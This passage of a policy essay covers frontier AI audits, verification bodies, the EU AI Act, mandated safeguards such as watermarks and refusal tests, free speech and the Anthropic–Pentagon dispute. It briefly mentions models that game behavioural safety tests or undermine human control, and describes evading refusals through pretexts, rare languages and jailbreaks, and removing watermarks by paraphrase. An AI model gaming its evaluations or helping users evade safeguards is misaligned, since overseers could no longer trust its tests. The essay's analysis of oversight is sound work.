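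The second examination assesses whether the precautions are good enough. Each very large developer would have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal licence. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval. The organization would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and its reports would have to describe any material limit on what it could see. If a developer dropped a planned check, as Anthropic did, the government would learn of it. Withholding information that the organization reasonably needed could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

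The verification body must report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the developer cannot soften the findings first. The developer has 14 days to say how it will correct any weaknesses, and the body then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the body must report again within a week. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order restricting the model.

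Redactions in the public version would also be open to a government review that Anthropic's were not. Federal officials, or state attorneys general who join the scheme, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they think is too broad. The Under Secretary could read the full text before deciding.

The design has weaknesses. The duty to hire a verification body can start as late as a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client, and the licensing rules could take six months to write. If nobody qualifies for a licence, the duty never starts. The bill also protects licensed bodies from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Insurers might refuse to cover a verification body without this protection, but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful, so the main reason has to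 be the threat of losing the licence.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The lack of such records seems important to me. An auditor who arrives months after a launch needs to know who approved it and what they had read, and a company can't show a record it never made. Requiring a dated, signed record of each release decision would cost little compared with an audit.

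### Illinois and the European Commission

Illinois is the only state to have enacted an audit requirement for frontier developers. Starting in 2028, they must be audited each year against their own plans. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would also have required audits, but the state's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act only require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

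Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission conduct its own examination of a model when the documents it requested under Article 91 are not enough to assess compliance. The Commission can also examine a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access through the developer's interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the examination. A developer that refuses access risks the fines described earlier.

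| Examination | Who picks the examiner | Question | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Is AI speeding up research? | Yes |
| Illinois audit | Developer | Has it followed its own plan? | No, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Developer | Has it followed its own plan? | No, if enacted |
| FRONTIER Act verification | Developer, from licensed bodies | Are its precautions adequate? | No, if enacted |
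| AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | Does the model comply, and does it pose systemic risks? | No |

Article 92 of the EU AI Act prevents a company from choosing its own examiner, and the Commission can ask whatever it needs to within the Act's limits. But the Commission can investigate only when it has a reason, so a developer might go years without an evaluation. Article 92 also mainly covers the model, providing for access to it and for written information, whereas an American auditor under the FRONTIER Act could interview the engineer who raised a concern. And the Commission would have to find enough qualified people, which its small AI Office may struggle to do.

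The voluntary European code asks signatories with the riskiest models to use independent outside evaluators, whom the developers choose themselves. Signatories don't have to do this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find anyone qualified.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor hired by a company has a reason to please it, even if both are honest. The FRONTIER Act bars a compliance auditor and the developer it audits from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the result. But a developer can comply with both rules and still hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

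The best evidence on how much auditors' independence matters comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where industrial plants had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system and picked their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

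Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and some of the same firms were working under both systems at once. The reformed audits also led plants to cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

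The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show precisely how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors and how much from checking their work. A language model is also harder to re-measure than a chimney, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, while two technicians with good instruments should get similar readings. The method fits the more factual parts of an audit best. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, recount the computation used in training, or confirm that a promised review took place.

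The FRONTIER Act includes one part of the Gujarat design. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which would work much like Gujarat's repeat measurements if a different body did it. As introduced, the bill lets the developer choose its verification body and doesn't create a central fund. Congress could have the Under Secretary assign the bodies and pay them from a levy on developers. Random assignment would be difficult while very few organisations are competent to do the work, but even if officials chose the bodies, keeping a contract would no longer depend on pleasing the developer.

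The bill also resists that pressure through its licensing rules. A verification body can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the body had identified the failure and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives it a reason to report problems even when its client would rather it did not. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report each year on whether the bodies had remained independent.

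An auditor can depend on a developer in ways other than payment. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work, yet Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges notes that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, that it shares a research centre with some of those employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. METR disclosed that, during the November assessment, one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

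METR has been willing to publish unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, and criticised the survey behind that conclusion. Parts of its November review were also unwelcome. But outsiders cannot tell what an evaluator that was friendlier to the developer or more afraid of it would have left out, and METR itself notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator's integrity cannot remove that worry as a legal right of access would.

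Commercial firms can have a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which also partners with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. Such a partnership should disqualify a firm from conducting compliance audits, but it is unclear whether it would, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "financial interest" for those audits.

An audit law can also fail if companies can decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. Most of the employers without a report may have acted lawfully,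 because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. As a result, an outsider can't tell whether an employer broke the law or was exempt.

Enforcement did not make up for this. New York State's comptroller reported in 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The frontier laws should do better because they cover a handful of well-known companies and define them by computation and money. The FRONTIER Act would also have the government publish a register of large developers, which would make a missing audit report easy to notice.

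### Auditing without an agreed standard

An accountant checks a company's books against rules that the whole profession knows, but no similar rules exist for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works in the field at METR, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on behavioural tests may only have learned to do well on the tests.

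If Cotra is right, an audit certificate could do harm by making a guess look like a measurement. A compliance audit mostly avoids this problem because auditors check whether the company followed its own plan, but a company with a weak plan can still pass.

The FRONTIER Act's verification bodies would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, which is an expected loss of 100 lives. If it also speeds up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives, it passes. Many people would reject that trade-off, and nobody can estimate either figure with much confidence. Two honest verification bodies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer could hire the one more likely to approve it.

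One reply is that standards usually grow out of practice. American companies were already publishing audited accounts in 1938, when investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $20 million of its assets. Its auditors had accepted the paperwork without checking the warehouses. The profession then made it standard to inspect stock in person and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them. On this view, early AI audits will be poor, but examiners will learn from their failures which records and tests matter. This reply is less reassuring because those failures may do more harm than the McKesson & Robbins fraud did.

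Cotra's title suggests a different remedy: publish the evidence so that many experts can argue about it and methods can improve. Standards would develop more slowly if each verification body kept its reasoning in confidential reports. Publication, however, conflicts with the secrecy that made METR's access possible. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the methods and the kinds of evidence in full, and withhold only the values that would help a competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts Anthropic's redactions as necessary to get any report, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

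Another answer is for auditors to state how much confidence their examination justifies. Accountants already distinguish reasonable assurance, where they gather enough evidence to say that the accounts are sound, from limited assurance, where they say only that they noticed nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest covers a short examination of a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. Higher levels require deeper access and cover the whole organisation. The top level requires continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

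Such levels would not establish how much risk is acceptable, so they answer only part of Cotra's objection. But they would stop a company from presenting a week of queries as equivalent to a year of unrestricted access. A legislature could also raise the required level as methods improved, rather than assume that the best methods already exist. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

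### Researchers without an invitation

All these audits depend on a small number of approved people. Curious outsiders find many flaws, but they risk a ban if the developer's terms of service forbid safety research. In the United States, a company might also threaten to sue them under laws against hacking or bypassing digital locks.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose that developers protect good-faith research that follows the developer's rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over such research, and a technical safe harbour would be a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. The technical one probably matters more from day to day, because lawsuits are rare, while an automated system can close an account in seconds.

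Independent researchers already have some protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But that policy doesn't bind private companies, and it is uncertain whether testing a chatbot for bias counts as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the rule against bypassing digital locks, partly because much of the difficulty came from terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not change. Signatories of the European code promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators to whom they give access, provided that the evaluators meet conditions such as leaving users' data alone. This promise does less for evaluators who have not been given access.

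Developers object that criminals would claim to be researchers. A request for help with a nerve agent looks the same whoever types it, and a company that can't suspend suspicious accounts loses a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that people who lose their accounts should have an independent appeal. A statute could adopt both measures and also require researchers to tell the developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. For the most hazardous subjects, such as biological weapons, I think it would be reasonable to protect only vetted researchers.

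A safe harbour gives nobody access to weights, staff or records, so it can't replace an audit. It would let far more people test the product that the public uses, and keep testing it after an audit ends. For instance, protected researchers could have tested GPT-5.5's final safeguards, which the UK institute had not been able to verify, from the day of release.

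## Safety features required by law

Auditors and outside researchers can report that a safeguard is weak or missing, but they can't make the developer fix it. A legislature can require a safeguard if it can describe it.

### Three ways to write the order

The simplest kind of legal requirement specifies a feature. For example, California requires companion chatbot companies to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. An official can check this by timing the reminders, without knowing how the model works. But the legislature has to choose the right feature, and its choice may become outdated. American rules required sealed-beam headlamps for decades, and carmakers could not switch to replaceable bulbs until regulators changed the rules in 1983. Similarly, a rule about on-screen notices could become pointless if people mostly talk to chatbots aloud.

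A government can set a required result and leave the engineering to the developer. Under China's safety standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, whether through training, a filter or both. Such a rule keeps working as technology changes, as long as the test still measures the danger. Officials need enough expertise to write a good test and to keep replacing the questions, because developers can train a model on old ones.

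The most open-ended requirement is a duty to take reasonable care. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $2 million filter would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The filter would save $5 million a year on average, so omitting it would be negligent.

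A duty of reasonable care adapts best to new technology, because a precaution can become reasonable as soon as somebody invents it. The legislature needs little technical knowledge to write the duty, but a judge or jury eventually needs a lot to apply it, and nobody can estimate well how likely a new model is to cause harm. A developer may also learn only after an accident that its precautions were inadequate. California's vetoed SB 1047 relied on reasonable care, and a draft bill in the US Senate would create a federal duty.

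The main requirements now in place mix these approaches.

| Law | Required feature | Key words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | Not needed if "obvious" | Applies since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Marks on audio, images, video and text | "machine-readable", "detectable" | Applies since August 2026; since 2 December for older systems |
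| EU AI Act, Article 5, as amended | Safeguards against sexual images of real people without consent, and against child sexual abuse material | "reasonable and adequate" | Adopted July 2026 |
| California SB 942 | Hidden marks on images, video and audio | "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" | Applies since August 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Self-harm protocol and notices on companion chatbots | "maintains a protocol" | Applies since January 2026 |
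| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Refusal of forbidden questions | At least 95 percent | Applies since November 2025 |

### Marks on AI output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires outputs to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking method must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and gave systems already on the market four more months to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. That period ended on 2 December.

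In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says that a mark is not enough unless people also have a means of detecting it. The guidelines exempt source code, very short outputs, and messages between machines that no person sees. The exemption for source code is large because much of what businesses buy from language model developers is code.

Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) attach a signed record to most files and hide a watermark in the content. Plain text can't carry an attached record, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Signatories must offer a free detector, but they may restrict the one for plain text to verified experts because its results are less reliable. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists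 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those who signed the part for developers.

California's SB 942 covers developers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. These developers must embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detector. The law doesn't cover text. The legislature postponed it from January to August 2026, so it took effect on the same day as the EU rule.

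The European rule has nevertheless changed the output American users receive. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that Anthropic decided to apply its marks everywhere, including in text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that models released since 2 August support marking from launch. OpenAI concentrated on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), although the code OpenAI signed also requires watermarks in longer text.

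### What happens when someone rewrites the text

In a simple text watermark, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves, called green and red. The model slightly favors green words wherever several words would fit. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the green words.

A 200-token passage of ordinary human writing would contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a marked passage of the same length contains 130, it is more than four standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 passages.

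If another model then rewrites the passage and replaces 140 of the tokens, the 60 it keeps are still 65 percent green, which gives 39 green tokens. About half of the new ones are green by chance, which adds 70. The total of 109 is no longer suspicious, since about one in nine human passages would score at least that high.

Experiments confirm that rewriting a watermarked text makes the watermark much harder to detect. In *SemField*, Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026) tested Google's SynthID watermark with the detector set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts. The detector caught almost every unaltered watermarked text. After a language model had completely rewritten the texts, the detector caught 11 percent of those from one test model and 8 percent of those from another. The models that wrote the original texts were tiny by commercial standards, so the exact figures may not apply to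 Gemini or Claude.

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report even worse results, with paraphrasing removing 98 to 100 percent of the marks their detectors had found. But the detectors had missed at least 70 percent of the marked texts before any paraphrasing, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a well-tuned system would perform. *VOW* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, a current commercial model, to rewrite the texts, and none of the tested watermarks remained reliably detectable.

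A better method may be possible. Gumma and colleagues put the signal in the meaning of sentences. Their software has the model write 64 versions of each sentence and keeps the one whose meaning best fits a secret pattern. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning and therefore some of the pattern, and the method still caught 66 to 76 percent of fully rewritten texts. Writing 64 versions of every sentence would be very expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the EU rule lets developers take cost into account.

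Text watermarks will mostly catch people who copy and paste. This helps a teacher or a website that receives thousands of lazy submissions, but it does little against a propagandist who takes an extra step to evade them. Axios notes that Claude may also mark an essay that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated, so a teacher who treated the mark as proof of cheating would sometimes punish an honest student. California was probably right to leave text out until the methods improve.

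### Chatbots and vulnerable users

SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, its operator must say that it isn't. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless the operator "maintains a protocol" for preventing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. For users the operator knows are minors, it must give the three-hourly reminders and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

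The statute requires the operator to publish its protocol but sets few standards for how well the protocol must work. A company could comply with a system that looks for the word "suicide" and misses a teenager who writes that everyone would be better off without her. The safety plans that developers write for their own frontier models raise the same problem, though anyone can test in minutes whether a chatbot misses such messages.

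From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that a company has unusually troubled users, a sensitive detector, or a detector that mistakes harmless text such as song lyrics for a crisis. The legislature could instead have asked for the share of genuine crises that the system missed in a standard test.

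Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A faulty notice can affect millions of people, which strengthens the incentive to comply.

Under Article 50(1), Europeans also have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. There is an exception for cases where this is obvious, which the European Commission limits to those where an average person in the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A coding assistant sold only to professional programmers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot does not. Telling users that they are talking to a machine prevents deception, but it probably does less for someone who already knows and is attached to the chatbot anyway. When a 14-year-old user of the companion chatbot service Character.AI killed himself in 2024, the service was already warning users that its characters' words were made up.

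Europe's newest requirement is closer to a duty of care. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans general systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs, but none of these is mandatory. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or reduce it enough, including when users try foreseeable ways around them. A developer that learns of a new workaround must respond to it. Developers of closed models can do this more easily because they can change the product for all users at once.

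### China's refusal test

China has gone furthest in setting quantitative safety tests. A technical committee issued the tests in 2024, and they are now part of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies must satisfy regulators before offering a chatbot to the public, and regulators use the standard to judge applications.

The developer, or a firm it hires, writes three banks of questions covering 31 listed risks and tests the model on a random sample from each bank.

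| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw a harmful answer | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

The third bank is a good idea that other governments could copy. Without it, a developer could pass the second test with a model that refused everything. The cap matters because harmless questions are much more common than harmful ones. If 1,000 of a million questions were harmful, a model that exactly met both limits would refuse 950 harmful questions and 49,950 harmless ones, so 98 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. The real share would be lower, because most people ask about ordinary things, unlike the awkward questions in the bank.

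The content of the tests is less appealing. The risks they cover include discrimination and violence, but also undermining national unity and the socialist system. Many of the harmless questions concern China's politics, history and national heroes. The model is not allowed to avoid these subjects, and its answers must be acceptable to the state.

A pass is a fairly imprecise measure of how often a model refuses forbidden questions. A model that refuses 285 of 300 such questions scores 95 percent. The standard error is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 300, or about 1.26 percentage points. That gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the model's true refusal rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 92 to 97 percent. A model with a true rate of 93 percent, which should fail, would still pass about one time in ten. If its developer could keep repeating the test with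 fresh questions, it would probably pass within seven attempts. Testers would need more than 1,800 questions to reduce the margin to one point.

A bigger sample would not make the test much more informative about determined users. The margin of error applies to questions like those in the bank, which are mostly direct requests for forbidden material. Somebody who wants the material can disguise the request, for instance by claiming to be a novelist or translating it into a rare language. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from each refusal and share what works. A model vulnerable to a universal jailbreak, like the one the UK's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5, could still score 100 percent on the direct questions.

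A government that wants to measure resistance to attack should therefore give skilled testers a fixed time to defeat the safeguards and record how far they get. The result would be less exact than a percentage and would depend on the testers, but it would measure how well the safeguards resist attack.

### The free-speech objection

An American developer could challenge many of these rules under the First Amendment. It would argue that a model is code and code is speech, that the model's answers are also speech, and that decisions about how it answers are editorial. If all of this is right, a required safety feature interferes with the developer's editorial decisions and must survive strict scrutiny.

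The idea that code is speech comes mainly from *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. But the panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive, and the court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. The panel's reasoning also fits language models poorly, because nobody learns a developer's opinions by reading billions of weights. Another appeals court held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that the government may regulate what code does, under a milder test, even when the code also communicates something.

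The claim that a chatbot's answers are protected speech is stronger. The mother of the boy who had used Character.AI brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let claims about the app's design go ahead. She left the speech question largely open, and she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The companies settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. The right to receive speech may well win some protection for chatbots, because people use them to learn about medicine, law and politics.

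Some required safety features restrict access to information more than others. A law that made chatbots refuse to discuss abortion would keep lawful information from adults, and a court would almost certainly strike it down. An invisible mark on an image withholds no information. A crisis referral adds a telephone number to the conversation, but a rule that also made the chatbot stop discussing suicide could hamper a novelist or a nurse.

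Developers can support the claim about editing with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. It sent both cases back without deciding whether the laws were valid, and it left open how to treat algorithms that only respond to users' behaviour. A developer that trains its model to be blunt, or neutral about politics, has a decent argument that it is making a similar choice. A law requiring the model to be more patriotic would override that choice. But a company that never built a suicide detector usually hasn't made a choice of this kind. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked whether a decision that owners hand over to an AI tool is still their own expression.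 The same doubt may apply to language models, since their developers can't foresee most of the answers.

Courts don't always apply strict scrutiny to laws that interfere with speech. The lenient test for factual disclosures should cover a notice that a chatbot is a machine. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied an intermediate test to a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages, and upheld it even though it burdened adults. States that protect children from sexual content on chatbots will rely on that decision. Requirements for image marks, machine notices and crisis referrals are likely to be upheld. A required refusal rate would be much less likely to survive, unless the questions concerned material such as weapons instructions or child abuse content. A requirement to refuse political questions, like China's, would be struck down.

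### xAI against Colorado

xAI tested some of these arguments in April 2026, when it sued to block Colorado's AI Act. The 2024 law told companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It was due to take effect on 30 June. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) describes the case as a conflict between developers' free speech and rules against such discrimination.

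On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law. Its main argument was that Colorado was in effect ordering companies to treat people differently by race and sex, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to do. It said the law would make companies prevent unintentional differences in results between groups, such as races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

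The exemption was the weakest part of Colorado's position because the state wrote a preference into the law. The rest of the department's argument is less convincing, because a lender can often reduce an unfair gap without treating applicants differently by race. It can remove a bad measure, such as a postcode that predicts race better than it predicts repayment.

xAI's speech claim was also uneven. It could have cited *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado's discrimination law could not force a designer to create wedding websites expressing a message she rejected. That would help if the state tried to change Grok's answers about race. But rejecting a job applicant is conduct, and states have regulated it for decades, whether a manager or a computer does it.

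No court settled these questions. In May 2026 Colorado's legislature repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one, due to take effect in 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies mostly on telling people about automated decisions. Besides the suit, the legislature faced pressure from businesses and the governor, who had wanted changes for two years. The lesson for other states is that a broad duty to prevent unfair results attracts more legal challenges than a requirement for a specific feature.

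### Lawsuits as an incentive

A state can also encourage safety features without listing any, by letting injured people sue. If a court may later find a chatbot defective because it lacked a crisis protocol, the developer has a reason to add one now.

There are signs that lawsuits lead developers to add safety features. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025, while it faced the Garcia case and similar suits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his suicide. Both companies also faced bad publicity, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and new bills in California, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason for these changes.

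Liability shares an advantage with a duty of care: nobody has to predict the right safeguard. It also lets plaintiffs obtain internal records through discovery. But it works only where harm has an identifiable victim and a provable cause. The parents of a harmed teenager may have months of chat logs, while a bank hit by a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

Liability also gives developers too little incentive to prevent very large disasters. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a yearly risk of one in 1,000 of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth the money to the public, but the company would spend more on it than it could expect to save. A legislature could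 reduce this gap by requiring insurance, if insurers would sell it, or it could require the safeguard itself.

A new EU directive makes it easier to sue over products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. This rule poses a particular risk to closed developers, because their private records are often the only evidence of why a model behaved as it did.

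### When the government wants fewer safeguards

Governments can also press developers to weaken protections. The best example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept two bans, on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

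In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

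The department could have let the contract lapse, as any customer may when it dislikes a product's terms. The designation went further by also restricting contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, which put pressure on a much larger part of Anthropic's business than the disputed contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude's continued use posed a national-security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s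 supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that the judges delayed the decision's effect, and that Anthropic disagreed with it and was considering further review.

The two rulings give developers limited protection. A court may stop officials from punishing a company for its views, but judges usually defer to the government on national security and on what it buys. A developer that keeps an unpopular safeguard could therefore lose the government as a customer even if it wins a retaliation claim.

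A safeguard is also easier to defend if the law requires it. The department demanded access only for lawful uses, so its demand would not have covered AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans if a statute had forbidden it. Anthropic had to rely on a contract term because, in its view, existing law did not go far enough. But legislatures often exempt the military from such rules. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's training-data law also has a defence exemption. The law is therefore especially unlikely to require the safeguards that a government is most likely to want removed.

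## Orders to correct, restrict or withdraw a model

Unlike general rules on crisis referrals or image marks, the order that the US government sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026 applied to two particular models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

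### One model or all of them, before release or after

American courts demand more procedure when a government acts against one company than when it makes a rule for everyone. The distinction comes from two tax cases in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that landowners had a right to a hearing when the city charged each of them for paving a street according to the benefit to their plot. In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it held that they had no such right when the state raised the taxable value of all property in the city by 40 percent. A single landowner lacks the power that thousands of taxpayers have to vote out officials who burden them all. A developer that must withdraw a model is in the same position as the landowners in *Londoner*. EU law also gives companies a right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against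 them.

If a product needs a licence, the company has to convince an official that it is safe before sales can start. If the government can only intervene later, sales continue until an official finds a problem and acts. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an American drug reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence. She didn't have to prove that the drug harmed babies, and the United States largely avoided the birth defects it caused in Europe. But the same power can keep a useful drug from patients while officials work through a queue.

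*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses aircraft, drug and nuclear regulation as models for licensing frontier AI. Developers would need approval to train a model, release its weights or offer access through an interface. Mark and Scher concede that official procedure may be too slow for the technology. Developers now release major models every few months, so a developer might replace a model before regulators finished a year-long review of it.

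Neither the United States nor the EU generally requires a licence to release a frontier model. China comes closest to requiring one, with its approval process for public chatbots. A 2025 US Senate bill, S. 2938, would have the government use test results to recommend licensing requirements, according to congress.wiki.

### The June order

The order against Anthropic combined the two approaches, because it imposed a licence requirement on models already on sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export-control law as the likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad about an AI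 model.

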